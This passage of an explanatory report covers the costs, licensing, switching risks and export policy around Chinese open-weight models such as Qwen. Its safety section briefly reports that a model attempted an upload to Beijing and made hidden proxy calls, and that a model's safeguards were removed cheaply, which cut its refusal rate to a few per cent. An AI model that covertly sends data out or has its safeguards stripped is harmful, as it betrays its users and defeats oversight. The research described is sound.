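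Researchers could test the missing step by training one inspection model on data from a single factory and another on data from 50, then trying both in a factory that had supplied no training data. If the second model did much better, pooled factory data would be a national advantage.

### What one task costs

In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost an average of $4.81 per million tokens and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20, although they scored the same on an index of general ability. The averages assume three input tokens for every output token.

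The scratched-table e-mail gives a more concrete comparison. Suppose the shop's agent calls its model ten times, reading 30,000 tokens and writing 10,000. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max flagship AI model without open weights*, gives Qwen4-Max's price as $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, so the e-mail costs:

0.03 × $1.50 + 0.01 × $4.50 = $0.09

FourWeekMBA, a business site that Stan cites, says Qwen4-Max's output price is 91 per cent below that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which implies that Astra costs about $50 per million output tokens. For self-hosting, renting an Nvidia B300, a powerful data-centre chip, cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to The Business Times.

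| Model | How the shop runs it | One e-mail | 3,000 e-mails a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Hosted by OpenAI | more than 50 cents | more than $1,500 |
| GPT-5.2, January price | Hosted by OpenAI | 19 cents | $577 |
| Qwen4-Max | Hosted by Alibaba | 9 cents | $270 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | On a rented B300 | 40 cents | $1,208 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | On the shop's own card | 4 cents | $110 |

The last row assumes $30 a week for the card and its electricity, and two hours of an employee's time at $40 an hour. The rented chip is expensive because it would sit idle most of the week. With 30,000 e-mails, the chip would cost 4 cents per e-mail.

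Running a smaller model on the shop's own card saves $160 a week compared with using Qwen4-Max, but the smaller model is likely to make more mistakes. Replacing one €640 table by mistake would cancel about a month's savings.

The table also assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, which is rarely true. Alibaba reports that the average cost per task in its internal Work360 test fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. The price per token fell by a quarter, which alone would have cut the cost to $3.32. Qwen4-Max must therefore have used about half as many tokens.

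Free models have evidently not forced OpenAI to sell its best model cheaply. They probably put more pressure on prices for routine work, where buyers can choose from many adequate models.

### How hard is it to leave?

DoorDash's six-month estimate applied only to switching away from a model embedded in a larger system. The company said it could switch away from most of its other models almost immediately. These estimates come from one company with many engineers. A small company might have a simpler system but nobody who knows how to change it.

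A company that runs an open-weight model itself can keep using it while switching to another, so it depends on the developer mainly for the next model. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights tomorrow, DoorDash could run its existing copies for six months while it prepared a replacement. A customer of a hosted model may not get that time, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

That limits what the developer can charge. Suppose the next Qwen would be worth $2,000 a year more to the furniture shop than the best free rival, and switching to the rival would cost $3,000 once. Alibaba could charge up to $5,000 in the first year before the shop did better by leaving, with $2,000 reflecting the better product and $3,000 the cost of switching. The switching cost rises as the shop builds more around Qwen.

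Dependence on a country is harder to escape than dependence on a company. The shop might move from Qwen to Kimi in a week and still rely on a Chinese developer for its next model. Competition between Alibaba and Moonshot protects the shop against high prices, but much less against Beijing restricting exports of both companies' models.

### From free licences towards payment

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Around the same time, it published the weights of its flagship under the stricter Qwen3.8-Max licence. According to eWeek, a company that sells a "model as a service" or an "AI work assistant" needs a separate licence once its total revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 consecutive months. The condition doesn't apply to internal use or to certain single-purpose tools.

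eWeek describes the small model as a way to win customers, and expects any truly successful business to end up paying when it moves to the flagship. This overstates the licence's reach, because a furniture chain with $500 million in revenue could use the flagship internally for nothing. The licence mainly affects large hosts that would use Alibaba's own model to compete with its cloud, and companies that sell office assistants built on it.

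In November Alibaba withheld the weights of its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, and in December it used the Apache 2.0 license again for the small Qwen4-35B-A3B. The House committees see Chinese developers' stricter terms as the start of a "monetization phase", in which the developers begin to charge customers who have come to rely on them.

Prices don't yet fit that description. Qwen4-Max costs a quarter less per token than the hosted Qwen3.8-Max did, and Alibaba kept its best models closed for most of Qwen's history. The company seems to charge for its strongest model and give away the ones that attract developers, as many software companies do. It would be more worrying if Alibaba stopped releasing good small models or raised its prices sharply after rivals left the market.

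### The distillation dispute

American developers complain that Chinese companies can give models away cheaply because they copied part of the work by distillation, or training on American models' answers. At $50 per million output tokens, a billion tokens of answers would cost $50,000. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36,000 times as many tokens, but a small amount of expert reasoning can teach a model skills that ordinary web text doesn't.

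The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed official accusation so far in September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of collecting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams and used resellers called "transfer stations" to hide where requests came from. The agencies say Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen's coding and customer service dialogue, which is what the furniture shop mainly uses Qwen for.

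The agencies' accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills but include no logs or sample answers. Some dates are also puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek could have used it for later versions of V3, but not for the original R1.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and claimed that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. In July it had also pointed to the short time between American and Chinese releases, as Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports. A short gap limits how much one model could have learned from another, but a developer can still copy by adding distilled answers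 in the last weeks of training.

The agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to companies that break a supplier's terms and disguise who they are. American companies that train their own models on published Chinese weights, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5, don't need to do either.

The best outside evidence is a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. Sources told Reuters that Z.AI had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American developers had improved their safeguards against distillation. If the sources are right, Z.AI relied to some extent on answers from American models. But that month it still released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says matches models three or four times as large.

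### Countermeasures and their costs

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their full allowance, and share what they find with cloud companies and resellers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so the answers are less useful for training.

Altered answers could harm honest customers. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 900 of them but also flags 1 per cent of the honest accounts. About 10,000 honest customers would then get worse answers without knowing why. An agent that handles thousands of e-mails at once might look like a distiller. Customers who feared being wrongly flagged would have another reason to run their own open model.

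The Commerce Department has acted to restrict the supply of computing power. It wants to stop companies from avoiding its chip restrictions by renting chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule, in force since 19 November, requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or 15,824 units, so the limit equals about 760 of these chips. Data centres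 that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule doesn't forbid distillation or restrict published weights, and it removes the unused export category for model weights that the department created in January 2025. It would affect Qwen users indirectly, through later or smaller releases. On 24 November the department also put a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List over suspected diversion of chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

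Washington has been more hesitant to punish the model developers. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but in June the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

A shortage of chips could lead Alibaba to publish more weights, so that customers run them on their own hardware, or to close more models, because it needs the revenue to pay for scarcer computing power.

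### American open-weight models

The United States has produced more open models than China, but fewer of the strongest recent ones. Luong cites a count of 622 American and 337 Chinese open models by the end of 2025. But in the ranking the House committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. After OpenAI released gpt-oss, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* said the United States could have the smartest open models again in 2026, but the committees' ranking suggests this has not happened.

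Meta, once the leading American supporter of open weights, withheld the largest Llama 4 model in 2025. Reports late that year suggested its next model would be closed, partly because Chinese developers had learned from Llama. Nvidia, by contrast, released Nemotron 3, an open-weight model for agents, in March 2026. Its reasons for releasing open models are likely to last, since people who download them need chips to run them.

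Google is probably the strongest American alternative for small models. It is second to Qwen in the number of derivative models, and a version of Google's Gemma that Airbnb fine-tuned matched the best hosted models at checking pricing rules. An American company that wants a model for one narrow job can therefore avoid Chinese weights without giving up much. It has fewer good choices if it needs a large open model to run a complicated agent.

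The House chairmen accept that companies have sound business reasons for their choices. Their July letter to DoorDash mentions capability, lower costs and customisation (excerpted in House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). They want to offer American developers federal computing power, which would make training cheaper, but a developer that gives its models away would still need something else to sell. Nvidia has chips and Google has a cloud business, while a start-up would have to build a business of that kind or rely on public money.

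### What free rivals do to safety

A developer achieves less by delaying a dangerous model if a free rival soon catches up. Suppose an American company finds that its new model can break into hospital networks and restricts it for six months. If an open model with the same ability appears after four months, the last two months of restriction cost the company sales and do little to keep the ability from criminals. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 followed Anthropic's Mythos Preview by about four months.

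The first four months still matter because selected defenders can look for flaws before criminals have an equally good open model, as they did with Mythos Preview. Free rival models therefore strengthen the case for using a delay to repair software quickly, and make a long delay without repairs harder to justify.

If Chinese developers train their models partly on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation, restricting an American model also slows the free rival that would make the restriction pointless. A company that releases its model early because it expects a free rival may therefore help that rival arrive sooner. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. The missed date for GLM-5.5 suggests that they do rely on it, but doesn't show how much.

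Cheap rivals could also leave developers with less money and time for testing. But companies can compete on safety when customers care about it. Stan notes that Alibaba's new safety measures for Qwen4-Max followed scrutiny of earlier Qwen models, including Cohere's report of the attempted upload to Beijing. Competition works less well when the danger is to people other than the customer. The furniture shop would pay for an agent that doesn't leak its orders, but it has no commercial reason to pay for a model that refuses to help someone else attack a hospital.

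Openness spreads safety research. Researchers used Qwen's weights to study how narrow fine-tuning makes models misbehave, and forumai's testers needed them to find the neurons behind the Alibaba proxy calls. Any developer can use such findings, but none has to, and users can remove the safeguards a developer adds. According to the House committees' report, it cost $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

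### What would show lasting dependence

High adoption could mean that customers are trapped or that they like the product. A price rise would help distinguish the two. If Alibaba raised the price of Qwen4-Max by half and a rival offered an equally good model for less, new customers would have little reason to choose Qwen. If existing customers stayed anyway, switching costs would be the likely reason. If new customers chose Qwen too, both groups would probably consider it better than the rival.

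Self-hosted use has no price, so it needs a different test. Researchers could ask 40 companies to replace Qwen with the best non-Chinese open model in a copy of their system, and record the time, the cost and any loss of quality. If most finished within a month and their agents worked nearly as well, a ban or an export restriction would be a nuisance but not a crisis. If the test were repeated every year and the same companies took longer each time, the House committees' warning would look increasingly justified.

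Hugging Face's count of new derivatives could give an earlier sign. Developers were publishing about 200 Qwen derivatives a day in the first half of 2026. If Alibaba fell behind its rivals and developers were still publishing Qwen derivatives at that rate a year later, habit would be a better explanation than quality.
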